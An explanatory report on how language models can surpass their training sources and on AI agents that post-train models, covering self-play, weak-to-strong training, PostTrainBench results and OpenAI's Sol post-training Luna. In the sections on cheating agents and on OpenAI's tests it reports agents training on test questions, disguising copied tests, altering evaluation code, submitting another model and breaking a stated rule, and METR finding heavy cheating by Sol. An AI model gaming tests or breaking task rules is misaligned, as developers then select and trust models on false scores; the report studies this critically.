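Language models need a substitute for the rules of a game, and running code can provide one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set problems and solve them:

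1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. It runs the program twice to catch random results.
3. The model, now acting as solver, sees part of this information and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and the solver earns a reward if it is right.
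5. The problem-setter earns 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It earns nothing if they all succeed or all fail.
6. Both rewards train the same model.

If the solver attempts a problem eight times, the setter earns 0.875 when the solver gets it right once and 0.125 when the solver gets it right seven times. This rewards the setter for writing problems that are hard but still solvable.

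A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way raised its average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. The self-taught model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice problems were about code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

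The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training, since the model had already learned from a lot of human text. The scores also come from one answer per question, so they can't show whether self-play taught the model anything its base version couldn't already do if given many tries. *CoSPlay* (2026), which presents a rival method, describes the gains as limited given how much training they require.

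Later systems have applied self-play to other kinds of work, sometimes with weaker checks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a software engineering system in which a model alternates between planting bugs and fixing them. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that Agent0, another self-play system, lets the solver use tools but treats the majority answer among its attempts as correct. Without an outside check, a mistake that most attempts share becomes a training target.

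*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model without human text. One part of the system searches the space of all possible programs for ones whose output is useful to learn from, and a model trains on that output. As the researchers used more compute, the model's loss on real-world data fell predictably, though it had never seen any. They call the work an initial proof of concept, and a model would need much more than a falling loss to be a useful assistant.

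### Learning from several teachers

A student can also surpass its teachers by averaging out their mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on transcripts of chess games sometimes played better than every player in the data. The effect depended on low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most likely options more often.

Suppose half the players in some position find the best move, and the rest split evenly among five different mistakes. A model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 50% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results, it does so 83% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it almost always does. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model play that mistake more often. Phi-4's majority votes likewise helped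 when the most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill denoising and describe two other ways a student can surpass its sources. In skill selection, the student learns which expert to follow on each subject, much as a model merged from specialists does. Skill generalisation is the only one of the three that produces an answer no teacher had, because the student combines what different experts know. Narrow distillation experiments have shown that students don't combine skills automatically.

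### Stronger students with weaker teachers

A larger student may already know things from pre-training that its teacher doesn't. Training can then bring that knowledge out even if the teacher's labels are poor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI as a model for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured the result as

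performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "ceiling" is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was comparable to GPT-2. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80%. In chess, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

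A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains how a student can gain by failing to copy. Under idealised conditions, with errors measured as average squared differences,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The theorem assumes the student can represent the truth. Training finds the function closest to the teacher's labels among those the student can represent, so the student doesn't learn mistakes that don't fit any of those functions.

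The gain disappears if the student also learns to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites larger experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually erased the student's lead over its teacher, even when the student was far more capable.

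In a more recent paper, *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a teacher that scored only 4.27% on competition mathematics. They trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was right, and used it to filter out the answers least likely to be right. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the remaining answers improved from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% it reached with correct labels. But it reached 26.0% without the filter, and the filter needed correct labels from an easier set of problems.

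Burns's formula can also count ability the student already had as a gain from weak-to-strong training. In this example, the student scored far above its teacher before that training began, so the formula would give a recovery of 63% of the gap even if the student had learned nothing. The "ceiling" is only what the student can do when trained with correct labels on the same task. Weak-to-strong training can therefore help a developer make full use of a stronger model, but the extra ability has to come from that model's pre-training.

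Newer methods pass on what the weak model learned rather than its answers. *Allspark* (2026) describes one in which developers compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning, then reward the large model for text that this training made the small model more likely to produce. This could save computing power if small models make discoveries that large ones can use. AI agents have also found better weak-to-strong methods in tests of automated research.

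### How far checkable work can go

Results from 2026 show that models can go beyond anything in their human training text when their answers can be reliably checked. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

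If a model solves about 9% of problems and its check accepts a tenth of its wrong answers, only about half of the accepted results are right. Proof checkers such as Lean accept almost no invalid proofs, so the results they accept are trustworthy even when the model rarely succeeds. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with Lean versions. About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts included checkable code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

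These results don't show whether the models found new kinds of reasoning or became reliable enough to chain together many familiar steps. The distinction may not matter much for surpassing a human teacher. But a proof checker can't check whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement captures the question people meant to ask.

### Work without an external check

Taste, long-term strategy and the choice of research direction consist largely of judgements like these. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) treats the dependence on checkable tasks as a basic limit of current reinforcement learning, and proposes learning from expert demonstrations instead. That widens the range of tasks a model can learn, but it again raises the question of how a student can become better than the experts it learns from.

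Some of the other mechanisms still apply. Combining many experts' judgements can cancel out their individual mistakes, but not a fashion they all follow. A larger student may have better judgement than its teacher's labels reflect, but Burns and colleagues' students recovered the least performance when predicting people's preferences. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to tasks that can't be checked. The best evidence in this report is that Absolute Zero's model improved at mathematics after training on code, but mathematics is also checkable.

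Outcomes show whether a decision in strategy or research was good, but only slowly. Suppose it takes three months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Eight attempts at each of 1,000 such choices, a small training set by the standards of coding, would require 2,000 years of experiments. A laboratory could run many experiments at once, but it would still have to pay for all of them.

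Small experiments finish faster than full training runs, so a model could learn from thousands of them. But it would learn to pick ideas that work at small scale, and some of those fail in a full training run. As with any imperfect grader, training the model harder on small-scale results could eventually make its choices worse.

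## Tests of AI agents that train models on their own

Small training experiments are cheap enough that researchers can let an AI agent run them on its own. They give the agent a model, a computer and a score to raise, and the agent chooses the data, the method and the experiments. This is model-led training on a small scale, although people still pick the model and the target.

### PostTrainBench

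Most of this work uses *PostTrainBench*, a test from Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (March 2026). Each agent got one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and one of seven benchmarks to improve it on. The agent had ten hours on a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. It had internet access but no starter code, training data or settings. The rules banned training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code and fine-tuning any other model. A judging model audited each run, and any run it flagged got the base model's score.

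In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. Opus searched the web for coding examples, wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. Nearly six hours later, the job hit a time limit with training 38% complete. With under four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training and added a missing file that the new model needed to load. That version solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and a last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus usage fees.

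The overall score compares each agent with the versions of the same models that their makers post-trained. It weights a benchmark by the inverse of the gap between the base models and the makers' versions, so closing the whole gap is worth the same 6.2 points on every benchmark. An agent's score is therefore

7.5 + 6.2 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₇),

where 7.5 is the base models' score and each *g* is the share of the gap that the agent closed on one benchmark.

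Claude Opus 4.6 came first in March with 23.2. The highest published score known as of early December is 39.0, from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system of cooperating agents that all run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The makers' versions score 51.1.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models shown a few examples | Opus 4.6, March | TrainExplorer, November | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
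| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
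| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The March result was less impressive than a tripling of the base score suggests. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, gave a score of 18.1. Opus 4.6 beat that score only because of function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, it did slightly worse than the worked examples.

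Much of the early gain comes from teaching a model to answer in the required form. A base model scores 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%, because it often fails to give a usable answer. Getting it to pick an option every time would close 60% of the gap to the makers' versions without teaching it any science. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 fairly easily by fixing such problems. They thought approaching 50 would probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

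By November the best system had passed that easy range, closing an average of 72% of the gap, up from 36% in March. Single agents without added machinery had also improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2 in *TrainExplorer*'s comparison. In creative writing and competition mathematics, agent-trained models still score far below the makers' versions.

### Beating the makers on one target

On a few individual tests, agents trained models to higher scores than the companies that made them did. One such test covers function calling, in which a model receives a plain-language request and a function's specification and must write the call with exactly the right values. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, while Google's own version scores 67%. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's own version, which the company had deliberately trained to use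 tools.

These results are less impressive than they look, because Google's version also has to chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and behave safely. The agent could sacrifice all of that for a higher score on one test, and PostTrainBench does not test what else the trained model can do. The 89% score was also not typical. The same agent averaged 30.8% on function calling across all base models and runs, partly because the judge voided several of its runs for cheating.

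A fairer contest would require one model that does well on all seven benchmarks. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) comes closer to this. Its agents get 24 hours and eight GPUs to improve a 30-billion-parameter model that handles text, images, audio and video. The researchers test one in three of the resulting models on tasks they did not tell the agent to improve.

### Cheating by training agents

An agent that controls the training data and can see the test can easily cheat to get a high score. When Rank and colleagues extended their evaluation to more agents, the judge raised 23 flags against five of them. Most were for training on test questions, either copied directly or disguised as new examples. In one case, the agent's fine-tuning attempts had produced garbage, so it submitted the maker's finished model instead. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent had altered the evaluation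 software to raise its score.

The flags cover different kinds of failure. One public dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the evaluation questions, so an agent could use it by mistake. In one run, an agent noted early on that the rules forbade generating training data with a paid OpenAI service, but it used the service after several hours of failed attempts. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see. By contrast, Opus 4.6 once renamed copied test functions but left their logic intact, which is hard to explain as an accident.

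Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so the link with ability is weak in this sample. The judge may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that had none.

Newer models still reward hack. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 before their main experiments. These models either gave erratic results or trained on test data, so the researchers went back to Opus 4.6. Some Fable 5 runs changed the official evaluation interface. Reward hacking like this harms a developer more in training than in most other work, because the developer uses the false score to choose which model to keep and build on.

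### What holds the agents back

A final score doesn't show whether an agent chose a poor plan or carried out a good one badly. Lim and colleagues separated the two in 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They defined a strategy as the choice of training algorithm, data source and sequence of stages. They counted everything else as execution, including the learning rate, example format and bug fixes.

Let *V*\* be the best score that any strategy could reach, *V*\*(*s*₁) the best score possible with the strategy the agent started with, and *V* the score it actually got. If the agent never changes strategy, its shortfall splits into two parts:

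*V*\* − *V* = [*V*\* − *V*\*(*s*₁)] + [*V*\*(*s*₁) − *V*].

Suppose the target score is 80, the agent scores 50, and its current strategy could reach 60 with perfect tuning. Tuning could then recover only 10 of the 30 missing points, and the other 20 would require a different strategy.

Agents built working training pipelines, found and repaired faults, and improved on the base model on every benchmark. Lim and colleagues call them reliable executors, which is somewhat generous, since 438 of the 1,338 runs never started a training job. However, the runs covered 20 combinations of model and software, including some weak ones.

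Agents rarely changed strategy. The researchers compared each training job with the next one in the same run and found a new strategy in 74 of 3,557 pairs, or 2.1%. The opening strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, started with supervised fine-tuning of all the model's weights in 72% of cases. In 90% of cases, those in OpenAI's Codex started with a variant that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

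The 2.1% is probably a little low, because the researchers could identify the data source for fewer than half of the training jobs to which it applied and may have missed some changes of data. Counting only the pairs with a known source raises the rate of data changes from 1.1% to 2.7%. A low rate isn't always a fault. On function calling, Claude Code's agents averaged 86% without ever changing strategy. The failure to adapt is clearer on AIME, where scores stayed near zero but even the most flexible group had a rate of change of only 10.6%.

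Lim and colleagues tested three possible explanations by running Opus 4.6 on one small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and three of the benchmarks (GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME).

One was a lack of experience. The researchers gave the agent a journal for its results, a library of advice drawn from open-source training projects, and a second agent that examined each trained model and suggested improvements. Together these raised the share of the gap closed from 48.6% to 75.1%. Removing the second agent lowered the figure most, to 56.8%. But in the runs the researchers examined closely, the main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and instead trained with 14 variants of supervised fine-tuning.

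The reviewer was also Opus 4.6. It identified the need to change strategy when it was only reviewing the work, but didn't act on that advice when it was doing the work, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

A lack of computing power for reasoning didn't explain it either. The better-equipped agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the plain one. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which could be chance.

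In one experiment, a person reviewed the agent's plan before training began. For AIME, the reviewer told the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning, with only a brief warm-up of supervised fine-tuning. The agent complied, and even dropped the warm-up after finding that the base model could already produce the right format. It could carry out the new strategy, but it got stuck in it just as it had in its own. Its best score came early, and it spent the rest of the time adjusting settings and repeating attempts that its journal already listed as failures.

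In another experiment, the researchers restarted each of three finished runs twice, using a model saved in the middle of the run. In one restart, they told the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. In the other, they told it to switch to a particular strategy, which in each case led to reinforcement learning.

| What happened after the restart point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME |
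|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's original continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The agent stuck with supervised fine-tuning every time it was told to reconsider. It did better on all three tests when it was told to switch, though a gain of two problems on AIME means little. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agents do not decide to reopen a strategy once they have committed to it.

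The evidence for that conclusion relies on hindsight. The researchers chose the restart points and new strategies after the original runs had finished, when they could already see that supervised fine-tuning had stalled. A person deciding during the run wouldn't have had that advantage. There was also only one run per benchmark. The remedy was reinforcement learning in every case, so a fixed rule to try it once fine-tuning stops helping might have worked nearly as well as human judgement.

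Lim and colleagues propose requiring the agent to state after every evaluation whether it will continue or switch. Pairs of restarted runs, one continuing and one switching, could also serve as training data for that decision. Their findings may not hold for the latest models. In six trial runs, Fable 5 sometimes did much better than Opus 4.6. Its best HumanEval score was 54.3%, compared with an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6. In another run, Fable 5 spent about 72% of its time investigating why training was slow and made no reliable gains.

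### Giving agents a better method

Several teams have tried to supply what the agents lack. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent instructions and tools, based on the habits of experienced engineers, for preparing data, training, evaluating, and keeping a log from which to plan the next step. For example, the agent must check the format of the benchmark's questions before it formats any training data. After each evaluation, it must decide whether each main failure came from the data, the training or the way the model was run.

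With these aids, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.21 to 26.94, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.13 to 19.58. Some of GPT-5.4's gain could be luck, since its repeated runs in the original PostTrainBench study had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The aids also seem to depend on one another. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the agent scored 32.6 with all the aids, 26.7 with none, and 20.2 when only the training tools were removed. Without the evaluation tools, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%.

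The designers of TrainExplorer aimed directly at the reluctance to change strategy. Before training starts, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 research papers and lists strategies that suit the task. Three more agents then work in a loop:

1. The first picks an earlier version of the training pipeline and proposes one change to it, such as a new data source or a different algorithm.
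2. The second writes the code, trains the model and evaluates it.
3. The third compares the results with those of the earlier version and records what the change did.

The agents change only one part at a time, so they can tell which change helped. An ordinary agent might add worked solutions to the data and change how examples are packed together in the same experiment, so it could not separate the two effects.

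TrainExplorer changed strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, and scored 7.3 points higher with the same underlying model. On the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6. So a wider choice of strategies probably helped. However, people gathered the system's library of papers, and the library's seven subject areas correspond closely to the seven benchmarks. The system may do worse on tasks for which nobody has collected the relevant papers.

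A third approach is to train a model to be a better trainer. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic pipeline to turn research papers and existing evaluations into 281 practice tasks. Frontier models worked on these tasks with extra guidance. The researchers discarded sessions that involved cheating, aimless changes of recipe or no measurable improvement, then fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the records of the remaining 324. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 29.5 that GLM-5.2 scored under the same conditions. The Qwen model took this test without the extra guidance, so it had learned some of it.

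This is distillation applied to the skill of training models, and a distilled student usually doesn't surpass its teachers. The student learned from frontier models' sessions, and the best agent in the same comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 36.4. The result still matters for recursive self-improvement because it means developers can train this skill like any other, using a score as the external check.

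Scores from these papers are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.4 running in Codex without extra aids scored 20.2 in the original study, 19.0 in TrainExplorer's comparison and 23.2 in the AutoTrainess experiments, which used a different chip. TrainExplorer's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than the 4.2-point gap between the highest and lowest of those scores.

### Choosing which experiments to run

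An agent's score on PostTrainBench depends both on choosing good experiments and on carrying them out well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) separates the two skills. A person or a model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every participant. Participants therefore differ mainly in judgement, and a poor programmer can still do well.

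Across eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. It needed roughly 43% as much computing to make the same progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, models first matched the best human attempts three to four months before Opus 5.5.

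This seems to conflict with the finding that agents rarely reconsider a strategy. Part of the reason may be that Opus 5.5 is much newer than the models in Lim and colleagues' study. TasteVal's set-up may also help, because the model only plans and interprets, so its working text doesn't fill up with error messages and logs. That would fit with the Opus 4.6 reviewer giving better strategic advice than the Opus 4.6 agent followed. If the set-up is the explanation, a developer could get better decisions from an existing model by having one copy plan and another do the work. Nobody has yet tested this directly, and the planner's decisions would have to override the worker's.

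Eight tasks are also a narrow sample of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) of Epoch AI answers no, citing early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval.

In Autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, a coding agent repeatedly edits the program that trains nanochat, a small language model, on a single GPU. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the loss on unseen text has fallen and discards it otherwise. This allows twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

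A loop like this can mistake random error for improvement. If an agent tries 100 edits that have no effect, and each measurement contains some random error, the best-looking edit will appear to be an improvement of about 2.5 times the typical error. Repeating the measurement for each apparent winner catches most of these mistakes and takes little compute at this scale. The loop's bias toward immediate gains is harder to fix. An edit that helps only in a longer run, or only together with another edit, shows no improvement after five minutes, so the loop discards it.

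The agents so far change the code or data between training runs. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that intervenes during a run. It reads the network's internal activity, looks for something the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the network itself. It can also insert short programs, which the company calls code layers, between the network's ordinary layers.

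doubleAI tested this on CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that require the steps of classical algorithms. A network trained on some input sizes tends to fail on the sizes in between, as if it had learned to sort lists of 8 and 16 items but not 12. Training for twice as long didn't help. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent on itself and raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%.

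doubleAI reported these results itself and calls them early. The choice of problems also favors the method, because a short program can carry out a classical algorithm perfectly. The company notes that code can't capture the countless statistical patterns in a large body of data, and those patterns make up most of what a language model learns.

### Discoveries that didn't carry over

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which Claude agents had to find a method for weak-to-strong training as well as apply it. Their best result recovered 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's ceiling. The best method in OpenAI's original language experiments, which used different models and tasks, recovered nearly 80%.

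The improvement did not carry over when Anthropic tried the approach on a production model. The agents had probably tuned their method to the particular small models and data they could experiment on, since random error can't explain a figure as high as 97%. Every researcher runs this risk, but agents can try far more variants against the same score, so they have more chances to find one that works only on those models and data. A developer can reduce the risk by hiding some models and tasks from the agents until they have finished.

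Anthropic also measures how much Claude can speed up the training of a small model, and Claude has reached a 52-fold speed-up. This target suits an agent well because a clock gives an exact answer within minutes. But the figure depends on how slow the starting code is. Frontier developers have already spent years making their training code faster, so they have much less waste left to remove. The rest of the process also limits the benefit. If the improved code accounts for half the time a project takes, making that half 52 times faster makes the whole project only

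1 / (0.5 + 0.5/52) ≈ 1.96

times as fast.

### From small runs to frontier runs

The agents in these tests succeed largely because they can try again after a failed attempt. In the runs that Lim and colleagues studied, agents averaged 3.8 training jobs and 13.8 evaluations within ten hours, and the GPU for a run costs about $30 at most. Opus 4.5 lost more than half its time to an over-ambitious first attempt and still finished with a much better model. A company training a frontier model can't restart pre-training four times to find out what works.

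Reluctance to change strategy would therefore do far more harm at the frontier. An agent that commits to its usual method before it has any results, and then only refines it, needs someone else to choose a good method. Small experiments could guide that choice, but Anthropic's result is a reason to be cautious about relying on them.

The small tests may also underestimate what agents could do with more resources. The makers' versions in PostTrainBench required teams of experts and thousands of GPU hours, so closing 72% of the gap in ten hours on one chip is a considerable achievement, even with a single target at a time. Many agents in the original study stopped well before the ten-hour limit. A leading company could also give its agents tested training software, stronger teacher models and records of past runs. Similar help improved scores in the AutoTrainess and TrainExplorer experiments.

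No PostTrainBench agent had to produce a model for general use, including tasks as different as answering tax questions and repairing software. OpenAI's Sol had a task closer to that when it post-trained Luna.

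## How much of training the leading laboratories hand to their models

OpenAI announced the Luna job in July 2026, when it launched the three GPT-5.6 models: Sol (the most capable), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). The job is the closest known case to a frontier model training another commercial model, although most of the method already existed when Sol started.

### Sol and Luna

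Luna had finished pre-training when an OpenAI researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex. According to The Decoder, the prompt told Sol to:

1. find the right training configurations
2. pick suitable GPUs
3. launch the training script
4. verify that everything was running correctly.

At the launch presentation, the OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close". Her colleague Jason Liu was more modest, saying that most of the configuration came from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. He estimated this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, which he still called "a huge deal".

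Two researchers working for two weeks do about 20 days of work. That is a lot to save with one prompt, but it is probably small compared with the work that went into the configuration. A configuration normally records the choices that matter most, such as the data mixture, the graders and the order of the training stages. Adapting it still takes some judgement, because a learning rate that suits a large model can be wrong for a small one, and problems that Sol solved half the time may be so hard for Luna that it never earns a reward. OpenAI redacted part of the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance it contained.

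Of the five jobs in training, Sol mainly operated the run, though it also made some of the smaller decisions. The public description doesn't credit Sol with writing Luna's training data or grading Luna's attempts. Models may have done both as part of the set-up Sol inherited, but that would be ordinary model supervision, which OpenAI had arranged earlier.

Sol's post-training of Luna shows that a model can carry out a whole stage of training from a short prompt and produce a model that people use. It doesn't test whether a student can surpass its trainer, because OpenAI designed Luna to be weaker than Sol. Luna ranks above GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, on OpenAI's internal index of AI research tasks, but its pre-training and the existing configuration also contributed to that result. To isolate Sol's contribution, OpenAI would need to compare Luna with a version that people had post-trained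 from the same base model with the same computing budget.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its staff had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The model helped people with parts of the job, whereas Sol later ran a whole stage.

### OpenAI's tests of self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a category for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model counts as "High" in this category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in the same month as the Luna announcement, places all three models below High, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* does the same for the updated versions of Sol and Luna.

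| Test | What the agent had to do | How Sol did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days | Better than GPT-5.5, but it solved only some of them |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Strong |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the pre-training of a small language model on one GPU | Much better than GPT-5.5 |
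| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small base model on one benchmark in five hours | Better than GPT-5.5, but often with a narrow set of strategies |

The NanoGPT score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI warns that a good score in such a small setup doesn't show that a model could design and operate a frontier pre-training run, or reduce its risks beforehand.

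PostTrainBench Lite is the most relevant test for Luna. It covers 12 combinations of base model and benchmark from the full PostTrainBench and allows half the time. According to the system card, Sol and Terra "do not yet reliably design and execute full post-training recipes" across different models and goals. Lim and colleagues found much the same weakness in other companies' agents. In the Luna job, most of the recipe already existed, so Sol didn't have to do the part it does badly. Letting Sol and Terra reason for longer didn't reliably help, because they sometimes tuned too narrowly to the evaluation and did worse.

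OpenAI also summarises an outside assessment of Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol can complete on its own, defining length as the time a person would need. It detected so much cheating that it didn't consider the result a robust measure of Sol's abilities. After reviewing other test results and OpenAI's incident reports, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI attributes the cheating partly to training that made Sol more persistent. Persistence helps an agent supervise a training run overnight, but by this account it also encourages reward hacking.

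These verdicts may already be out of date, because OpenAI began rolling out a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, around the start of September.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

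The best-known figure in that report, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, measures how long the agents run. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI divides the agents' running time into eight-hour days and doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach therefore adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method in the same time.

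Usage also varies widely between researchers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By the November report the median was $2,400 at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers at $23,000. The two reports may price computing differently, so it is uncertain how much usage grew.

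The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is more informative because it estimates how often agents finish their tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March | Finished unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
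| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and rose even faster for the longer ones. But researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures understate the agents' progress if researchers handed over harder work as the year went on, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit an agent.

Agents with a 46% success rate are also unlikely to finish a whole project alone. If a project consists of five tasks of two to four hours each, and an agent has an independent 46% chance of finishing each one unaided, its chance of finishing all five is 0.46⁵, or about 2%. In practice, a person repairs the failed step and the agent carries on, so agents can save a lot of labour but still depend on people. The September report is consistent with this, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention,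 according to Kahn.

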